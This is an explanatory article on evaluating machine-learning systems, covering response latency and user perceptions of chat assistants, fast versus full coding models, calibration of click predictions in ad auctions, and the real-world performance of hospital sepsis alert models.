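Anthropic doesn't explain why limiting visible text hurt the model's coding. The model may work out its next step partly in the notes it writes between actions, in which case limiting the notes also limits its thinking.

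Small losses like this are easy to miss. If a change lowers the share of tasks a model completes from 70% to 67%, a team would have to run each version on a separate set of about 1,900 tasks to distinguish the drop from chance. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. Even a large test can miss the problem if its tasks don't depend on what the change damaged. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the hidden text. It has also promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might reduce intelligence.

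### How people judged a deliberate delay

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on what users told them about speed and quality, but an experiment with 240 people suggests that the wait itself can affect how good an answer seems. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) built a chat program around GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds between sending a message and seeing the first word. The model did the same work in every group, and the program created the delay by holding back its answer. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

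Half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the other half asked for advice, such as whether to take a promotion or a new job. Each person completed three tasks, then rated the assistant from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. Usefulness averaged 6.19 at 2 seconds and 6.44 at 9.

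The evidence is stronger for thoughtfulness than for usefulness, because both longer delays differed significantly from the short one. For usefulness, only the difference between 2 and 9 seconds was significant, and with seven qualities tested, one such result could fairly easily be due to chance. Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust.

Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking. 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits, and only 7% described frustration or a similar reaction. About a fifth of the people in the 20-second groups said they had not noticed any delay.

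So when a company asks users to compare a fast model with a slow one, the slow model may get a better rating partly because people waited for it. A team could separate the effect of waiting from the quality of the answers as Booking.com did, by adding a group that gets the fast model with an artificial delay. Any advantage of the slow model over the delayed fast one would have to come from the answers.

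The experiment can't show whether real users would leave. Tan and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a research website, and paid them $4 to complete a study that typically took 25 minutes. Someone who gave up would normally lose the payment, and the study offered no faster assistant to switch to. ChatGPT's users can close the app, use a competitor or not ask at all. OpenAI would see that loss over the following days or weeks, but the study gave each participant only one session.

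For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that people sent about as many messages with long delays as with short ones. They had three tasks to finish, whatever the wait. At about six messages per person, a 20-second delay added up to two minutes over the whole session. A person who asks ChatGPT a quick question while cooking may have less patience. The delays were also much shorter than the several minutes that a reasoning model can take. (Surveys that ask people how long they would wait, covered in a later section, have a related weakness, because nobody loses any time by giving a patient answer.)

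The experiment is therefore compatible with the claim that ChatGPT's router reduced daily use. People may find a slow answer more thoughtful and still come back less often. A team that wants to know about both ratings and continued use has to measure them separately.

### Offering both speeds

A company can partly avoid this choice by offering a fast model alongside a slow one. In February 2026, OpenAI released a research preview of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on special chips from Cerebras. At that speed, the 6,600 reasoning tokens in the earlier example would take less than 7 seconds instead of 47.

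The smaller model is also less capable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands, Codex-Spark scored 58.4% and the full model 77.3%, so Codex-Spark failed 1.8 times as often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) recommends it for work in which a programmer watches and corrects the model, such as a small edit or a change to a page's layout. By default, Codex-Spark makes only minimal changes and doesn't run tests unless asked. The full model is for long tasks that it can carry out alone.

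The scores also suggest when it makes sense to try the fast model first and use the full one only if it fails. Let t be the fast model's time per task and T the full model's. Because Codex-Spark fails on 41.6% of tasks, the average time is t + 0.416 · T, compared with T for using the full model every time. Trying Codex-Spark first is faster if

t < 0.584 · T

The calculation assumes that each model takes about as long on the tasks Codex-Spark fails as on the others, and that the programmer notices each failure immediately. If checking an answer takes longer than waiting for the full model, trying Codex-Spark first saves no time. Codex-Spark therefore suits changes that a person can judge at a glance.

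At 1,000 tokens per second, delays outside the model matter more. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens and contacts the server 50 times, with half a second of overhead each time. Writing takes 10 seconds and the overhead takes 25. While developing Codex-Spark, OpenAI cut the overhead of each exchange with the server by 80%, which would reduce the 25 seconds to 5. It planned to make the faster connection standard for its other models.

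OpenAI has since started letting customers pay for faster responses without switching to a smaller model. Its Pro 500 plan, introduced in September 2026 at $500 a month, includes Ultrafast, which runs GPT-6 Astra faster in Codex and in ChatGPT's agent for longer tasks. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans can't get Ultrafast even if they buy extra credits.

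## Click predictions in advertising auctions

Speed was the deciding requirement in the last three cases. An advertising platform also has to answer within milliseconds, but it can lose money even when its predictions arrive on time and rank the ads correctly. The platform multiplies each predicted click probability by a bid, so predicting 1% instead of 0.5% doubles the result.

Each Google search starts an auction that determines which ads appear, in what order, and how much advertisers pay for a click. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model that estimates how likely the searcher is to click each ad. Google earns money only if someone clicks, as McMahan and colleagues point out, so a high bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns the company nothing.

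### When the less valuable ad wins

The expected revenue from showing an ad once is the bid per click times the probability of a click. Suppose two ads compete for one space, and the winner pays its full bid for each click:

| | Bid per click | True click rate | True value of 1,000 views | Predicted click rate | Predicted value of 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | $1.00 | 2% | $20 | 2% | $20 |
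| Ad B | $3.00 | 0.5% | $15 | 1% | $30 |

Although the model predicts twice B's actual click rate, it still ranks A as more likely to be clicked, so the AUC for the pair doesn't change. But the overestimate raises B's value in the auction to $30, so the auction shows B and the platform earns $15 instead of $20.

Many auctions charge the winner only enough to beat the runner-up. With correct predictions, A would win and pay $0.75 per click, because 20 clicks at that price match B's $15. With the doubled prediction, B wins and pays $2 per click, because the platform expects ten clicks and ten at $2 match A's $20. B gets only five clicks, so the platform earns $10 instead of $15, a third less.

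B overtakes A once the model overstates B's click rate by more than a third. If the model had doubled both rates, A would still have won, by $40 to $30. An error that affects all ads equally can still do harm, because platforms often show no ad. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Factory Floor*, a later account of Google's search ads, that the system has to compare each ad's value with the value of leaving the space empty. That comparison depends on the probability itself, so doubling every rate would make the system show ads that aren't worth showing.

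### Calibration ratios and log loss

Advertising companies usually check calibration with a simple ratio:

calibration ratio = predicted clicks / observed clicks

The number of predicted clicks is the sum of the model's probabilities. In the example, over 1,000 views of each ad, the model predicts 30 clicks in total and 25 happen, so the ratio of predicted to actual clicks is 1.2. The ratio is 1.0 for A alone and 2.0 for B alone, so the error is in the predictions for B, which the combined ratio does not show.

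Companies still use this ratio. *GateSID* (2026) describes a new recommender for an online shop and reports the ratio for items grouped by how long they had been online and how often people had seen them. The old model predicted too few clicks in every group, while the new model's ratio stayed close to 1.0 without a separate correction.

The ratio does not measure whether a model can tell good ads from bad ones. Log loss responds to both calibration and ranking. It is the yes-or-no version of the log perplexity used for Smart Compose:

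log loss = −y · ln p − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the person clicked and 0 otherwise. For an ad with a true click rate q, the average loss is −q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p). Its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p equals q, so predicting the true rate gives the lowest average loss. For ad B, the average loss is 0.0315 at the correct prediction of 0.5% and 0.0330 at 1%, about 5% higher, although the AUC is the same.

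Log losses from different data are hard to compare. Even a perfect model has an average log loss of 0.098 if every ad has a 2% click rate, and 0.693 if every ad has a 50% click rate. McMahan and colleagues therefore compared models only on the same data and looked at percentage changes from a baseline. They also broke the results down by country and search topic, since a small overall gain can hide worse predictions in some countries.

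### Correcting the probabilities

Some miscalibration has a known cause. Clicks are rare, so platforms often save computing time by training on all the clicks and only some of the non-clicks. If an ad gets 20 clicks in 1,000 views and the platform keeps one non-click in ten, the training data contain 20 clicks and 98 non-clicks. The click rate then appears to be 17% instead of 2%. If w is the share of non-clicks kept, this formula recovers the true rate q from the model's prediction p:

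q = p / (p + (1 − p)/w)

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system that corrected for this kind of sampling. Google instead avoided the bias during training by giving more weight to the searches it kept that had no clicks. Facebook's model combined decision trees with logistic regression and did over 3% better than either method alone.

When the cause is unknown, engineers can learn a correction from recent outcomes. Platt scaling does this with just two numbers:

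1. Collect recent ad views that the model did not train on, with the prediction for each and whether the person clicked.
2. Convert each prediction p to its log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Find the numbers a and b that give the corrected predictions p′ = 1/(1 + e^−(a·z + b)) the lowest log loss.
4. Apply the same a and b to every new prediction.

If the model predicts twice the true odds of a click for every ad, the best fit is a = 1 and b = −0.69. This changes a prediction of 1% to about 0.5% and one of 4% to about 2%. A value of a below 1 makes the predictions less extreme.

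Isotonic regression can follow a more complicated pattern of errors. It assumes only that a higher prediction should never get a lower corrected value. In this invented example, the engineers have sorted 40,000 views by prediction:

| Prediction | Views | Clicks | Observed rate | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 80 | 0.80% | 0.75% |
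| 2% | 10,000 | 70 | 0.70% | 0.75% |
| 4% | 10,000 | 250 | 2.50% | 2.50% |

The method starts with the observed click rate at each prediction. The views predicted at 2% had a lower click rate than those predicted at 1%, so it merges the two groups and gives both their joint rate, 150 clicks in 20,000 views. It keeps merging groups until the rates never fall as the predictions rise. The corrected values fit the data well, but the auction can no longer use them to distinguish between ads in a merged group. With little data, the corrected values can also reflect chance differences rather than real ones.

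A correction layer is a separate step between the model and the auction that applies a correction of this kind. Google's layer at first used the function

τ(p) = γ · p^κ

and learned γ and κ with Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts, in this case clicks. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 1, for instance, it halves every prediction. For small probabilities this is almost the same as Platt scaling. Isotonic regression then did significantly better for both very high and very low predictions. The layer could also apply different corrections to different parts of the traffic.

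Keeping the correction separate lets one team improve the model while another works on the auction. But McMahan and colleagues warn that the correction's effects are hard to guarantee, because corrected predictions change which ads win and therefore which clicks are used to fit the next correction.

### Training for ranking without losing calibration

By 2022, Google was using AUC within each search as its primary measure of accuracy because it tracked the company's business metrics well. To improve it, the engineers trained the model with an additional ranking loss, which compares clicked ads with unclicked ones. This raised the measure by 0.81%, while doubling the number of hidden layers raised it by only 0.13%. Anil and colleagues considered any gain above 0.1% significant.

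The ranking loss also made the predicted probabilities less reliable. It depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every ad's score within a search leaves the loss unchanged. With this loss alone, the same score could correspond to a 1% click rate in one search and 3% in another, so a single correction curve could not fix both.

Google therefore trained on log loss and ranking loss together and added a penalty for bias in chosen groups of examples. For a group of n examples with an average error of b, the penalty works out to

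n · b² / (2α)

where a larger α makes the penalty weaker. Squaring b stops a positive error in one group from cancelling a negative error in another. When the engineers used bands of predicted click rate as the groups, the variance of the bias across the bands fell by more than half.

They also used groups of ads in unusual places, such as ads with high click rates at the bottom of the page. Good ads usually appear near the top, so a model can wrongly learn that position causes all the clicks and undervalue good ads lower down. The penalty reduced the bias in three such groups by 15%, 75% and 43%, while the overall loss rose by only 0.03%.

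### Errors that cancel out

A single correction curve fails when ads with the same prediction have opposite errors. Suppose half of the ads with a prediction of 1% have a true click rate of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%. The prediction is right on average, so neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression would change it. If ad B were in the first half, it would still beat ad A. *Field-aware Calibration* (Pan, Ao and colleagues, 2019) identifies such errors in specific subsets of data as a source of unreliable predictions.

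If the platform knows something that separates the two halves, it can correct them differently. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta does this for hundreds of models, not only in advertising. A correction layer trains decision trees on the original prediction and other features, such as a user's country. The trees find combinations of features for which the predictions are too high or too low and adjust those predictions. Because correcting one group's predictions can make another's worse, the method repeats the process on the corrected predictions until log loss on separate data stops improving.

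In A/B tests on 27 models, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. Across more than 120 models, it improved log loss for 88.7% and expected calibration error for 86.0%. Calibration error did not improve for about one model in seven, so a team should still test MCGrad on its own model.

Sometimes the feature that separates the groups, such as the type of click, is unknown until after the auction. Advertisers often care about conversions, such as purchases, so a platform has to predict how many clicks will lead to one. *MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Meta's platforms, taps on an ad's main button lead to conversions nearly four times as often as social actions such as likes, which also count as clicks.

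Suppose half of all clicks are taps, 4% of which lead to a purchase, and half are likes, 1% of which do. If a model predicts 2.5% for every click, its ratio of predicted to actual purchases is 1.0 overall, but 0.63 for taps and 2.5 for likes. An ad whose clicks are 90% taps has a true conversion rate of 3.7%, while one whose clicks are 90% likes has a rate of 1.3%. Because the model predicts 2.5% for both, the auction undervalues the first ad and overvalues the second.

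A correction layer can't look up the type of click, because the click hasn't happened yet. Meta's model instead predicts how likely each type is and how often it leads to a conversion, then adds up the results:

P(conversion) = Σₖ P(click of type k) · P(conversion after a click of type k)

In a live test, this raised conversions per click by 2.80%. Shen and colleagues also report a cumulative gain of 0.98% in Meta's main metrics over several launches.

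Shen and colleagues prove that a single prediction could in theory score just as well, because a perfect model would already account for the likely mix of clicks for each ad. Splitting the difficult estimate into parts helps because a real model can learn each one more accurately.

### Losing calibration before the auction

A score that is well calibrated when the model produces it can be badly calibrated by the time the auction uses it. Somani, Joshi and colleagues measured this in Microsoft's search ads in *Lost in the Funnel* (2026). Their score estimates the probability that an ad is relevant under a fixed set of rules, not the probability of a click, so they could check it for ads that no user had seen.

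In two regions, the expected calibration error of the model's predictions was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points at the model's output. Just before the auction, after the system had filtered out some of the ads, it was 7.8 and 8.1 points.

Filtering can make accurate scores wrong. Suppose 100 ads each have a score of 60%, and 60 of them are relevant. If a filter keeps the 50 with the highest bids and only 25 of those are relevant, their scores are still 60% but should now be 50%. A filter that used only the score would not cause this problem, because it would treat all 100 ads alike.

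Microsoft fitted an isotonic correction to about 500,000 ads that had passed the filters, and tested it in two regions for 20 days. Pre-auction calibration error fell by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. Because the old scores had been too high, fewer ads passed the quality threshold after the correction. Ad coverage fell by 3.1% and 9.2% respectively, while the click-through rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%. Quick exits from the advertisers' pages also became less common.

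Better calibration gave users fewer and more relevant ads in this test, but Microsoft's revenue measure did not change significantly in either region.

### Corrections that go out of date

A correction to a model's click predictions may become inaccurate within a day. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested this on 40.4 million ad views that the company Avazu logged over ten days in 2014. Liu trained logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data, then corrected their predictions for each of the next four days. Each correction used data from the six hours before the period it applied to. Liu then repeated the test with the training period moved forward by a day.

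The corrections removed up to 61% of the calibration error, but they made it worse in about a third of cases (14 to 17 of 48, depending on the training run). In the worst case, logistic regression had predicted a click rate 0.71 percentage points too low the evening before, so Platt scaling raised the next day's predictions. The uncorrected predictions for that day were already 0.31 points too high, and the correction increased the calibration error from 0.54 to 1.12 points.

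A longer period helped, up to a point. For 36 cases that allow a fair comparison, this is how often the correction did harm:

| Data used for the correction | Cases made worse |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15–18 of 36 |
| 6 hours | 13–17 of 36 |
| 12 hours | 3–5 of 36 |
| 24 hours | 9–11 of 36 |

The improvement at 12 hours came mainly from covering a longer period rather than from having more data. When Liu used only as many views as in a single hour but spread them over 12 hours, the correction kept 88% of the benefit. The best period may differ elsewhere, since all the data come from one company and the test days overlap.

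Researchers often test click models on examples picked at random from the same days as the training data, which can hide this problem. For logistic regression, this made the calibration error look 38% to 45% smaller than it was on the first day after training. McMahan and colleagues had avoided this flaw in testing at Google by testing the model on each new example before training on it.

### Which to put first

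Calibration matters in an auction, but a calibrated model can still be useless, like the one that gave every card payment a 2% chance of fraud. A model that gave every ad the average click rate would predict 1.25% for both A and B. The auction would value A at $12.50 and B at $37.50, show B, and lose the same quarter of the revenue as it did with the miscalibrated model.

No correction layer can repair the average-rate model, because the layer has to give equal predictions equal values. A model that ranks well is often much easier to fix. Refitting and applying a correction to 12 hours of Avazu data took Liu less than two seconds on a small virtual machine, and the correction changed AUC by at most 0.0002 in the main tests.

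In Liu's results, the choice of model also affected log loss more than recalibration did. Replacing logistic regression with DeepFM, a neural network, lowered log loss by 0.0032 to 0.0072 on every test day, while recalibration never changed it by more than 0.0009 in either direction. A team that rejected DeepFM on a day when its probabilities were slightly off would have lost the larger improvement.

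Recalibration also had little effect on profit. Liu simulated a bidder that bids its predicted click probability times a fixed value per click, and pays the next-highest bid when it wins. Recalibration changed the bidder's profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Bidding slightly too high wins only a few extra views, at prices just above their value, so the bidder loses little on each.

These small effects are consistent with the auction example. The calibration errors in Liu's data were at most 1.2 percentage points, with an average click rate of 17%, while the model in the example overstated B's rate by 100%. Errors that large need fixing before launch, and so do differences in calibration between groups of ads that regularly compete with each other.

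A platform can fit the same kind of calibration correction to every candidate model, using ads that have reached the auction, and compare the models' log loss on later days. It can then check the calibration ratio for each important segment. If one segment's ratio is still far from 1 and no known feature can correct it, a model with a slightly lower AUC but more even errors across segments may earn more.

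## Sepsis alerts in hospitals and the limits of staff attention

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, so many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Unlike an advertising platform, which acts on its predictions automatically, this software relies on a nurse or doctor to check the patient after an alert, and they have other patients to care for.

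The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic includes in the electronic health record software it sells to hospitals, is one of the most widely installed sepsis alert systems. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers used it, representing hundreds of hospitals. The model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

### The evaluation at Michigan Medicine

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and other company-reported data.

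Michigan Medicine had chosen to alert staff at a score of 6 or higher. At that threshold, the stays divide like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff who checked each flagged patient once would have to check about eight to find one case. If they rechecked patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would need 109 checks to find each case that developed within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

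The researchers also called the model's calibration poor, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital therefore couldn't treat a score of 6 as a 6% risk.

Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 660 got antibiotics in time without its help. The other 183 did not, and an alert might have helped them. About 40% of the patients the model missed (roughly 680) also did not get antibiotics in time, so the model flagged only about a fifth of the patients whose treatment was late.

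Epic replied that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but the model would then miss more than 67% of cases, and its AUC would still be 0.63.

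### Why the developer's figures were higher

Some of the gap probably comes from differences between hospitals. Epic had built the model on data from three health organizations that did not include Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, even though sepsis was defined the same way at each. An AUC measured at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will perform at another.

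Epic had also defined sepsis differently. It used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, objected that a model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

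A model can also do well on a test by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage. The Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its risk estimate could rise after a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them. An ordinary test would count the resulting alert as a success, although the doctor learns nothing new from it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay and repeated the calculation with earlier and earlier cut-offs. The strictest version stopped at the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test:

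| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it is a poor measure of early warning. The usual remedy, counting only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, isn't enough, because staff had already ordered a test or treatment by then in 85% of the sepsis stays. When scores from after those orders were also excluded, the model did no better than chance.

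Label leakage explains only part of the drop, because a model also has less data early in a stay. The median record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so perhaps more than half of its loss came from having to predict earlier.

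The test may also have somewhat understated how well both models perform. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while a typical stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. A patient's highest score over several days tends to exceed another's highest score over a few hours, even if the two are equally ill, which can lower the AUC.

### Net benefit

An AUC doesn't show how many alerts a hospital will get, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. It also doesn't show whether eight checks per case is too many. To judge that, a hospital has to decide how many needless checks it would accept to find one case of sepsis.

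Net benefit builds this decision into the score. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Let TP be the number of true positives (sepsis patients flagged), FP the number of false positives (other patients flagged) and n the number of all patients:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p/(1 − p)

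Here p is the lowest risk at which checking a patient is worthwhile. Like the bank's threshold for blocking payments, it depends on what each outcome is worth. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains that if checking a patient with sepsis brings a gain G and checking one without it causes a loss L, then L/G = p/(1 − p), which is why the formula weights false alarms by p/(1 − p). A hospital that sets p at 10% accepts nine needless checks for each case found, so each false alarm cancels a ninth of a true positive.

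In the Michigan data, TP/n is 843/38,455, or 0.0219, and FP/n is 6,128/38,455, or 0.1594. With p at 10%, the net benefit is 0.0219 − 0.1594/9 = 0.0042. That is worth as much as finding 4.2 cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. This table gives the result for two values of p, again per 1,000 stays:

| | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at a score of 6 or higher | 13.5 | 4.2 |
| Alert on everyone | 17.2 | −37.4 |
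| Alert on no one | 0 | 0 |

A hospital willing to make 19 needless checks to find one case of sepsis (p = 5%) would do better to check every patient than only those the model flags. At p = 10%, using the model is better than checking everyone or no one. The model is worth using only if p lies in the narrow range between 5.4%, the share of unflagged patients who had sepsis, and 12.1%, the share of flagged patients who did. This range cannot be calculated from the AUC.

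The calculation counts patients whom staff were already treating as true positives. If only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics count, the net benefit at 10% falls to −14.9 per 1,000 stays, which is worse than having no alerts. The alerts would then be worthwhile only for a hospital willing to check 38 patients for each one it helps. This count is probably too strict, because staff can quickly dismiss an alert about a patient already on antibiotics.

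Net benefit can also help choose between models when one ranks patients better and the other is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict prostate cancer, one of which had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A decision curve applies the threshold p to each model's probabilities, so it counts the wrong decisions that miscalibration causes.

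### A limit of 20 alerts a day

Using a single value of p means counting every needless check as equally harmful. In practice, the thirtieth check of the day may take a nurse away from someone who needs help, or may not happen at all. Michigan's data cover 319 days, so the model flagged about 22 patients a day, of whom fewer than three had sepsis. Suppose the staff can check only 20 patients a day.

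In this invented example, a hospital of similar size admits 120 patients a day, 8 of whom have or develop sepsis. Two models rank the patients by risk:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Sepsis cases among the top 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Sepsis cases among the top 40 | 7 | 6 |
| Net benefit per day at p = 5%, top 20 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Net benefit per day at p = 5%, top 40 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

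The hospital should choose Model A and check 40 patients if it has no staffing limit. If staff can check only 20, it should choose Model B despite its lower AUC, because Model A's advantage comes from patients ranked 21st to 40th, whom staff would not have time to see.

The hospital could also install Model A, send all 40 alerts and let the staff choose which to check. If they picked 20 at random, they would find 3.5 cases on average, fewer than if the model had sent only its top 20. A threshold that is too low therefore wastes time and can also reduce the number of cases found.

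The number of alerts that staff can handle can change quickly. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused the Epic alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources. More than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who were very ill.

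### Epic's second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses decision trees and trains on each hospital's own data. It also replaces the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 health care organizations still had the original.

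Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. The four health systems had each replaced the old model with the new one, and the old one kept running in the background for comparison. The new one did better everywhere. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
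|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but a larger share of its flagged patients were false alarms than at Oregon Health & Science University. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, so false alarms outnumbered true cases four to one even though the false alarm rate was low. The thresholds also differ too much for one hospital to copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases.

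The new model appears to rely much less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. For patients the model correctly flagged, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site.

These results probably still overstate the model's performance. Staff were seeing its alerts, and an alert can lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 definition uses to identify a case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of patients with sepsis hadn't changed from earlier years. They also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of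 sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

The number of alerts also depends on how a hospital uses the scores. The AUCs in the table count each patient once, as do many studies of sepsis models, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When Wong and colleagues instead counted every prediction during a visit, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. The per-patient AUC suits a hospital that puts a patient on a watch list after one high score, while the per-prediction AUC is closer to what a nurse experiences when every high score triggers a new alert. Depending on the site, that nurse would get 24 to 69 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, as Wong and colleagues simulated, reduces interruptions but can't make the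 remaining alerts more accurate.

### TREWS and deaths from sepsis

Better predictions and fewer alerts matter because they might save lives. The best-known evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers developed at Johns Hopkins with nurses and intensive-care doctors. After feedback from staff, one hospital's version alerted only after a sign of organ damage, giving up some warning time to avoid false alarms.

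*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits, about one per 15 visits, and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system using the Epic model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. It attributes much of TREWS's better results to clinicians' part in its design, but notes that the two systems also differ in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

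In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis monitor from Bayesian Health, the company behind the commercial version of TREWS. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reports that in a test on 7,732 hospital visits, the device flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases and did not flag 89.5% of other patients. If 3% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, those rates mean that about one flagged patient in five has it. The stated goal was for the lower end of the margin of error to exceed 80% for both rates, but for sepsis cases the lower end was 74.2%.

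Bayesian Health says sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians act on its alerts in time, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. The figure comes from a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found that those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, warns that the two groups may still differ in other ways because response times were not randomly assigned.

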